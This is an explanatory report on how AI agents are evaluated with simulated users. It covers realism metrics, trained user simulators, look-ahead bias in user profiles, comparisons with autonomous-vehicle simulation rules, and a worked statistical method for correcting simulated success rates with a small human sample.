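GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent as an assistant on maths and programming problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM gave the assistant about 76 per cent of the task information, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4o. It also added demands far more often (43.8 against 1.1 per cent), such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users may also leave out information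 and add demands, but if they do so less often than UserLM, the 57.4 per cent score is too low.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that imitation teaches a model a person's tone but not their opinions. The models they trained by imitation sounded like the real person but often took the opposite side. HumanLM instead infers the person's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communicating before it writes a reply. During training, a language model compares these guesses with the real reply and rewards the ones that fit.

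Across six collections of real responses, including book reviews and emails, HumanLM's replies scored 16.3 per cent higher for agreement with the real ones than the best alternative's did. For chats with AI assistants, the score rose by only 4.3 per cent, from 5.83 to 6.08 out of 100. Wu and colleagues also had 111 people answer a Reddit post and rate three simulated versions of their answer. HumanLM's version came closest for 41.4 per cent of them, compared with 30.6 and 27.9 per cent for the other two models. These results are good evidence that HumanLM can predict opinions, but reacting to a post is a different task from getting an agent to change an order.

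*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared both trained simulators with 22 general-purpose models. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 types and compared how often each type occurred among real and simulated users. A score of 0 would mean every type was equally common in both groups.

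| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |

HumanLM and UserLM match much larger models despite having only eight billion parameters each. But even the best scores are about nine times the human baseline for coding and 20 times for writing. UserLM's lead on writing is doubtful because its training data overlap with the test conversations. Mehri and colleagues found that a mix of two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either did alone.

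### Borrowing a real person's habits

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, give an unmodified language model a real person's habits to copy. They used GPT-4o to turn the messages of 7,275 WildChat users into profiles of up to 15 commands, each with quotations from that user. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, and its quotation is "the most the most famous food". The quotations show the model how strongly to express each habit, since commands alone can produce a caricature. The persona prompt that made GPT-5-mini less accurate on τ-bench had no such examples.

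A judge then compared simulated conversations with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour, and the profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. Most of the 24.2 per cent came from technical knowledge, which matched 93 per cent of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7 to 33 per cent. Some of this gain may come from leakage. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from the conversation being tested, but in 150 of the 600 cases the user had no other conversation, so the commands still came from the tested one.

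When simulated τ-bench customers received randomly chosen profiles, the agent's average success rate fell from 48.3 to 45.1 per cent on airline tasks and from 68.4 to 64.9 per cent on retail tasks. The change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3 points, depending on the model playing the customer. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they did not check whether the new rates were closer to the agent's success rates with real people.

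Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, did make that check. Their system, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's style and behaviour, then translates the numbers into written commands for any language model. It can also generate new lists, and so new users. To train it, they contrasted real users' messages with what language models wrote at the same points, without using any success rates. They then compared several simulators with 483 conversations in which people had played τ-bench customers and the agent had succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The table gives the gap between the simulated and human success rates, in percentage points, for newly drawn profiles:

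| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

CUE made the success rate clearly more accurate with Gemini and clearly less accurate with Llama, and the differences with GPT-5.4 mini are small enough to be due to chance. Yet with all three models, a judge found CUE's customers harder to tell from people than customers with no profile. So a simulated user can become more lifelike while the success rate becomes less accurate.

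The success rate with UserLM differed from the human rate by 39 points, the largest gap for any simulator in the table. UserLM was trained on brief summaries of people's goals, and specialised models had already scored poorly with τ-bench's long, detailed roles. The gap is a good reason not to assume that GPT-4o's lower scores in maths and programming with UserLM as the simulated user are more accurate.

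### Profiles that give away the ending

A user profile based on a finished conversation may reflect what the agent did as well as what the user is like. If an unhelpful agent annoyed a customer, the profile may call the customer "easily frustrated", and the simulated customer will then be annoyed with a good agent too. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) call this look-ahead bias and illustrate it with a shopping agent.

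Suppose customers buy 80 per cent of the time when the agent recommends one item and 20 per cent of the time when it recommends another. The agent in the logs recommended each item half the time, so the share of customers who bought was

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

Suppose half the customers in an old agent's logs bought something. A developer labels each customer "buys" or "doesn't buy" and trains a simulator to act out the label. If the developer tests a new agent with the same mix of labels, half the simulated customers will buy regardless of what it recommends. With real customers, an agent that always recommends the better item would sell to 80 per cent, and one that always recommends the worse item to 20 per cent, but in the simulator both would sell to 50 per cent. Comparing the simulator's overall purchase rate with the logs wouldn't reveal the problem, because both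 rates are 50 per cent.

The error can also grow with the length of the conversation. To correct it afterwards, a tester would have to weight each conversation by the ratio of the real probability of the user's messages to their probability in the simulator. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that if each turn's factor in this weight has a variance of at least $\eta$, the variance of the weight over $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, that is 1.6 after 10 turns and 16 after 30, so a few conversations would dominate the result.

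They suggest using only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as patience, or updating the simulated user's mood at each turn based on what has happened so far. Another option is to give the simulator a description of how the new agent behaves. *TRACER* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of hiding the final outcome from the model that writes the profile, so the profile can't include, for example, whether the customer eventually left contact details.

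### Why a better prompt wasn't enough

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared prompting with retraining in a simulator of people who search for information by conversation. With its default prompt, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. An automatic search for a better prompt reduced the simulator's messages to 11.0 words, but the share that were polite rose from 21 to 39 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for real users.

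A classifier could still tell the simulated messages from real ones. Its score is the chance that it rates a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulator | Classifier's score |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Prompt with real messages as examples | 0.94 |
| Best result from prompting | 0.84 |
| Retrained on real messages | 0.45 |

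Prompting failed because it changed the length of the messages more than their content. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between users' messages and a full statement of what they were looking for was 0.56 for real users, 0.51 for the retrained simulator and 0.23 for the default one. A prompt asking for short messages lowered the overlap slightly, to 0.19. Huang likewise found that showing a simulator real examples did not correct the points at which it pushed back.

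Zerhoudi and colleagues first fine-tuned the simulator, a small open model, on real messages from a search competition. They then had it write several versions of each message and trained it on those that the classifier rated most human. The first step produced nearly all the improvement, since the classifier's score was 0.45 after that step and stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 during the second.

Three human judges also tried to pick out the simulated user in 30 trials each. They identified the default simulator 28 to 30 times but the retrained one only 4 to 11 times. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell the retrained simulator from a real user. But a judge who was guessing would be right about 15 times and almost never as few as 4, so at least one judge must have noticed a difference and mistaken the simulated user for the real one.

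They then tested whether the added realism made an evaluation more accurate. They ran a keyword search for each message and scored the top five results for relevance from 0 to 1. For 116 difficult messages, the real users' wording scored only 0.016 on average.

| Source of the message | Words | Overestimate of the search score |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 28 | 0.136 |
| Default messages cut to a realistic length | 11 | 0.071 |
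| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | 0.087 |
| Retrained simulator | 12 | 0.014 |

Retraining removed about 90 per cent of the bias. The remaining 0.014 could be due to chance, although it is nearly as large as the real score. A developer who required a score of at least 0.05 before launch would approve the search system based on the default simulator's result of about 0.15, but reject it based on the retrained simulator's 0.03. On 41 easier messages, no simulator showed a detectable bias.

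AutoSim needed no retraining for its ranking of 12 search systems to agree with official relevance assessments, because a language model was already good at judging relevance. The ranking still agreed with those assessments when the team removed the simulated user's persona.

The competition's organisers wrote the "real user" messages in this study, so the retrained simulator may have learned to write like them and not like ordinary searchers. The keyword search also ignored the earlier conversation, which real users rely on when they write short messages. In AutoSim's ranking tests, the same kind of search did nearly three times as well when the messages were rewritten to include that context. A modern search assistant that does such rewriting might show much less bias.

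### Do better simulators train better assistants?

Suh and colleagues also tested their trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat conversations held out from the training data. Language models graded each answer against a checklist written for that request.

| Simulated user in training | Beat the original assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
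| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Better prompts for the simulated user helped, but training it on real messages helped more. A larger model made the WildChat-trained user even more useful, raising the assistant's win rate to 75.0 per cent, while larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. Compared with plain role-playing, the WildChat-trained user helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing. It made no significant difference in maths or programming, where success depends less on the conversation.

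WildBench somewhat favours the WildChat-trained user because both draw on the same source. People's preferences in the writing study are a more independent check, but they covered only the plain role-playing model, so it is unknown whether people would also have preferred an assistant trained with real openings or personas. These experiments also measure how useful a simulator is for training, and a simulator that improves an assistant could still give the wrong success rate in a test.

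### Ten deliberate faults

A realism metric is useful only if worse simulators score lower on it. Zhou and colleagues, at UCLA and the AI evaluation company Arena, tested existing metrics for this. They had a simulated user replay real work sessions with AI agents, once normally and once with a deliberate fault, and checked whether the faulty version scored reliably lower.

Four faults made the simulated user approve broken work, favour one agent, pursue a different goal or drop its requirements. Five others made it stop early, reveal everything at the start, change language, change writing style or debug the agent's code. The tenth turned a real user's annoyance with the original agent into a permanent trait of the simulated user, as in look-ahead bias.

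| Set of metrics | Faults detected, out of ten |
|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 6 |
| VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users | 5 |
| SWE-Together, based on software developers' sessions | 6 |
| Behavioural part of the User-Sim Index | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' own | 10 |

None of the four existing sets of metrics detected favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Even the best of VISTA's metrics nearly always scored a group of simulated users who approved broken work above a group of normal ones.

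The perfect result for the new metrics is less impressive than it looks. The same team chose the faults, designed the metrics in response to the gaps it found, and set the rule for success. Faults chosen by another team would be a fairer test. The rule also counts a fault as detected if any one measure in a set falls reliably, so a set with many measures has more chances to succeed than a single index. Even a slight fall can count, and the measure that detected early stopping scored the normal replay higher in only 56 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. When Zhou and colleagues used their best measure to filter individual conversations, a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the faulty ones kept only 10 per cent of the normal ones.

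Early stopping even raised the new metrics' realism score for groups of users. The normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so stopping it early brought its average session length closer to theirs. Part of the score compares the two averages using $100 \times \min(r, 1/r)$, where $r$ is the simulated average divided by the real one. If real users send ten messages on average and simulated users send 15, the length score is 67. It rises to 100 if every simulated user stops after ten, even if some leave before checking the work.

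Some of the scores for individual sessions are also debatable. In one example, a real user wanted help starting a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its topic, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping its goal, but the new metric recorded a major change of goal. However, the opening request named no topic, and the real user settled on alternate history only after saying "I like that idea". A real person who heard different suggestions might also have chosen a different topic.

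Zhou and colleagues then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. The columns show how well each simulator ranked nine agents, how closely its users, as a group, behaved like real users, and how well it preserved each person's goal, requirements and manner.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Group behaviour | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
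| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three measures. SimulatorArena's ranked agents best, but the Sonnet simulator beat it on both measures of realism. The difference in ranking is small. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the reported rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.44 mean that SimulatorArena's simulator ordered 30 pairs correctly and Sonnet's 26. MIMESIS-9B, the only one trained specifically to simulate users, came last overall, but it received only a goal, while the profile-based simulators received a detailed description of the user.

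A simulator's score can also depend on the assistant it talks to. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, the same simulated user completed 62.8 per cent of its workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8 per cent when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. The longer replies served as the simulator's memory. A version that kept its own record of the conversation was affected much less by the assistant's style.

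### A common target, as in driving

The Waymo challenge has given developers of simulated traffic shared recordings and a common target. Its score has flaws, but researchers could find them because everyone used the same measure. Developers of simulated users mostly choose their own conversations, judges and metrics, so a 45 per cent match in one paper can't be compared with a classifier score of 0.45 in another.

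Parts of a shared test already exist, such as Liu and colleagues' eight-dimension comparison. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gives a simulator 150 real conversations to continue, and scores the user's feedback, meaning and style separately because similar wording doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. But a public set of conversations soon becomes training data, as WildChat has, so a lasting benchmark would need a hidden test set with regular additions.

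It would also need several people to attempt the same task with the same agent, to show how much real users differ and therefore what score to expect from a perfect simulator. And it would need to record whether each person got what they wanted. Without that record, a benchmark would reward simulators for writing lifelike messages even when they make the success rate less accurate, as CUE did with Llama.

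Researchers should also test the same population with agents of different quality. In Google Research's *ConvApparel*, people talked to either a good or a deliberately bad shopping agent. Researchers can train a simulator only on conversations with the good agent, then check whether simulated frustration rises with the bad agent, as people's frustration did. The Waymo challenge has no such test.

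Conversations are harder to share than trajectories because people reveal personal details in them. Suh and colleagues limited their human study to writing tasks partly for this reason. Paid participants can consent to publication, but they usually pursue an assigned goal. A company's customers have real goals, but the company would have to remove names, addresses and order details before sharing their conversations. A simulated customer needs such details to complete a task.

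## How can simulated results be tied to real outcomes?

A realistic-looking simulator can still give the wrong success or crash rate, so testers need to compare it with real outcomes. Driving regulators require manufacturers to justify their simulations, and crash records supply a real rate for the simulations to match. Testers of AI agents rarely have such records, but they can repeat a small sample of tasks with people and use the results to correct a much larger simulated test.

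### What driving regulators require

In 2021 the UN Economic Commission for Europe, where countries negotiate common vehicle rules, presented a "multi-pillar" method for assessing automated vehicles. It combines simulation with track tests, driving on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, takes a similar approach. Approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

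A manufacturer that submits simulated results also has to show that its simulation is credible. It must:

- describe the simulation's purpose, assumptions and known limits;
- document the data behind it and keep every version used for approval;
- find out which parameters affect the results most;
- compare simulated measurements with real ones in a chosen set of scenarios;
- estimate the remaining uncertainty and allow a suitable safety margin.

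The regulation doesn't specify how closely the simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the tolerance, and has to justify them to the authority.

These requirements apply to models of traffic as well as models of brakes and radar, but the credibility rules hardly mention simulated people. The phrase "road user interaction" appears once, in brackets with the road network and the weather, as an example of what a manufacturer might validate. The suggested measures include speeds, positions and the moment of braking. None covers how often drivers give way or make mistakes, or how they respond to an unfamiliar vehicle. An assessor could demand such evidence under the general clauses, but could also accept a simulation with well-tested sensors and poorly tested drivers.

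The track tests don't fill this gap, because they can use dummies instead of people. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, which shows whether the vehicle stops for a person but not whether a person would have stepped out in front of it. The assessment includes real people in the public-road tests and after launch. Every year, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle's safety record is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. That comparison could expose a bad traffic model, but only after the vehicle is on the road.

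*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for automated valet parking but left the credibility requirements unchanged.

UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, could take effect as early as the end of January 2027. Countries adopted it at a UN forum on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will enter into force six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

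According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers ways of judging a simulation's credibility but adds no obligations. How closely anyone examines the simulated drivers may therefore depend on the assessor, as it does under the EU rules.

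The United States isn't a party to the agreement behind that regulation, but it helped draft a parallel Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country would then begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text.

### A simulation matched to Michigan's crash records

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared simulated traffic with real crash records. They simulated the streets of Mcity, a University of Michigan test site with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule. Because drivers simulated this way hardly ever crash, the team added a model of human error. At every time step, each driver had a small chance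 of ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while.

The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The types and locations of the crashes also matched closely. Liu and colleagues had used the same crash records to set the error probabilities, so the match mainly shows that the tuning worked, as with the NeuralNDE simulator. They say it confirms the simulation's fidelity, but drivers who lapse often but briefly could produce the same total as drivers who lapse rarely but for longer. An automated car might handle one kind of driver well and the other badly. A stronger test would fit the model to some years or cities and predict the crashes in others.

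The team then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in this traffic. Using importance sampling to make dangerous moments more common, they ran about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An error in the traffic model is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the simulated drivers made dangerous mistakes ten times too often, and each crash required one such mistake, the corrected rate would still be about 100 times the human rate. The same error would matter far more for a vehicle whose estimated crash rate was close to a human driver's.

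The tests also exposed a fault that sometimes left Autoware stuck in a roundabout, and its developers confirmed and fixed it. To expose a fault like this, simulated drivers only have to produce the situation that triggers it, even if they don't behave dangerously as often as real drivers do.

To check the simulation physically, the team installed Autoware in a Lincoln and drove it around the real Mcity. They report crashes "consistent with the simulation testing results" but don't give the number of laps or the crash rate. The surrounding cars were still virtual, and software sent their exact positions to Autoware, bypassing its sensors. The track test therefore showed how a real car responds to Autoware's commands but did not test the simulated drivers. The team also tested a Tesla with a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but there were no simulated Tesla results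 to compare them with.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report the same crash rate. They also report that Autoware passed six of 14 scripted manoeuvres, the same number as before, but the result changed for four of the 14:

| Manoeuvre | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Fail | Pass |
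| Another car drifts over from the next lane | Fail | Pass |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | Pass | Fail |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | Pass | Fail |

The number of test cases changed for three of these four manoeuvres, so the team probably redesigned some of them. So a vehicle's result in a scripted test may depend on exactly how the tester moves the other car, even when the overall score stays the same.

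Checking a predicted crash rate against real roads takes a lot of driving. If the rate is 3 crashes per million miles, a tester needs about 96 crashes, or 32 million miles, to measure it to within 20 per cent. Only a large fleet can drive that many miles. Near misses are more frequent, so a tester could check the prediction sooner by counting them, as long as the simulation reproduces the relationship between near misses and crashes.

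### Correcting a simulated success rate with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. In a test of an AI agent, simulated conversations can serve as the predictions.

Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks with simulated users only, and $n$ further tasks twice each, once with a person and once with a simulated user. Let $f$ be 1 if it succeeds with the simulated user and 0 if it fails, and let $Y$ be the same for the person. The corrected success rate is the simulated average plus the average difference between people and simulated users on the paired tasks:

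$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

If both sets of tasks are random samples from the same source, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{N} + \frac{s_{Y-f}^2}{n}}$$

where $s_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated results and $s_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences.

In an invented example, a shop's agent succeeds on 78 per cent of 2,000 simulated requests. The shop picks 200 more requests at random and has the agent attempt each with a person and with a simulated user:

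| | Succeeded with simulated user | Failed with simulated user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with person | 124 | 4 | 128 |
| Failed with person | 28 | 44 | 72 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The average difference is (4 − 28)/200, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 78 − 12 = 66 per cent. The variance of the simulated results is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. The agent's two results differed on 32 of the 200 requests, so the variance of the differences is 32/200 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The standard error is then

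$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1716}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.1456}{200}} \approx 0.0285$$

| Estimate | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated users | 78% | 76.2–79.8% |
| 200 people | 64% | 57.3–70.7% |
| Both, with the correction | 66% | 60.4–71.6% |

The simulated result has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the simulator's bias. The corrected estimate is as precise as a test with 283 people. At the prices in *SimulatorArena*, 83 extra human conversations would cost about $460 and the 2,200 simulated ones about $220, so simulation would save a modest amount, about $240.

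### When the correction helps little

The corrected rate also equals the human result plus an adjustment for the choice of tasks: 64 + (78 − 76) = 66 per cent. The simulated users did slightly worse on the paired requests than on the other 2,000, which suggests that the paired requests were a little harder than average. If the simulator overstates success by the same amount on every task, the error cancels out and doesn't affect the corrected rate. However, the tasks that are harder for people must also be harder for the simulated users.

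If it doesn't, the correction can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Testers can avoid this by giving the adjustment a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{\text{Var}(f)\,(1+n/N)}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human average, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the simulated averages on the large and the paired sets. In the shop example, $\lambda$ is about 0.67, the estimate is 65.3 per cent and the standard error falls to 2.7 points. With a very large simulated set, $\lambda$ is the slope of a line that predicts human results from simulated ones. Bean and colleagues found slopes near zero when simulated patients and real people tried to name a medical condition, so the simulated patients would have added almost nothing to an estimate of the human results.

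Even a perfect simulator can fail to help if each task has only one simulated run. Suppose the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time on half the tasks and 33 per cent on the other half, with both people and simulated users. The human and simulated results on a task will often differ by chance. The variance of these differences is 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the human results, so the unweighted correction widens the interval. If the tester averages many simulated runs of each task, the variance of the differences drops to about 0.13. Repeating the simulated runs is therefore an inexpensive way to get a more precise estimate from the same human sample.

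The correction adds nothing if people have already attempted every task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people attempted all 165 τ-bench tasks, so the two simulated averages would cancel and leave the human result. The paper's general advice to check simulators with people is more useful for larger benchmarks, where people would need to attempt only a random subset of the tasks. The subset has to be random because a correction measured on easy tasks may be wrong for hard ones.

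A tester also needs new pairs for each new agent, because a simulator can be biased towards one agent over another. The corrected figure applies only to people like those in the sample, so a sample of people paid to play a role gives an estimate only for paid role-players.

The method fails almost completely for rare crashes. A car that crashes 3 times per million miles has about a 74 per cent chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash. If the matching simulation also has no crashes, every difference is zero, and the formula treats the simulation as perfectly accurate.

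Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, using a few real trials and many simulated ones. They paired each real trial with a simulated copy to correct the results from the larger simulated set, and used confidence intervals designed to hold for small samples. This reduced the number of real trials needed for similar precision by 20 to 25 per cent. The reduction with simulated customers could be smaller or larger, depending on how well they predict which tasks people will find difficult.

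### What a benchmark report should disclose

To judge a success rate measured with simulated users, readers need to know how the tester produced the users and whether anyone compared them with people. A benchmark report should therefore give these details:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model playing the user, its version and its settings | The same agent can score differently with another model as the user |
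| The full prompt, and any tools or fixed answers | A change meant to make users more lifelike can make the success rate less accurate |
| The human check: how many people, on which tasks, with what success rate | A realism score doesn't show whether the success rate is accurate |
| The population the users represent, and who took part in the check | An agent may do better with some groups of people than with others |
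| Which episodes the tester left out | Leaving out conversations that went wrong can change the score |

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes its participants in enough detail to show where its result may not apply. They were American adults aged 18 to 80, with an average age of 39; 44 per cent were female and 34 per cent were non-White. The result may not apply to a shop whose customers are mostly retired or mostly outside the United States.

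Exclusions also matter in driving simulation. Liu and colleagues left out laps in which the simulation or the vehicle behaved abnormally, for example when the vehicle got stuck. Leaving these laps out is reasonable when measuring a crash rate, but a passenger would count a stuck car as a failure.

The EU's driving rules require manufacturers to put much of this information about a vehicle simulation in a "simulation handbook". Manufacturers must also be able to rerun a random simulation with exactly the same result. A benchmark whose simulated user runs on an AI company's model may not stay repeatable in this way, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Publishing the complete conversations would at least let others check what the simulated users did.

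However, the handbook goes to the authority, not necessarily to the public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that the details of companies' own driving tests are still largely inaccessible.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations that are reproducible and valid outside the test environment. But the code is voluntary, concerns severe risks, and has no specific rule on simulated users. A company can follow it and still publish a customer-service score without naming the model that played the customer.
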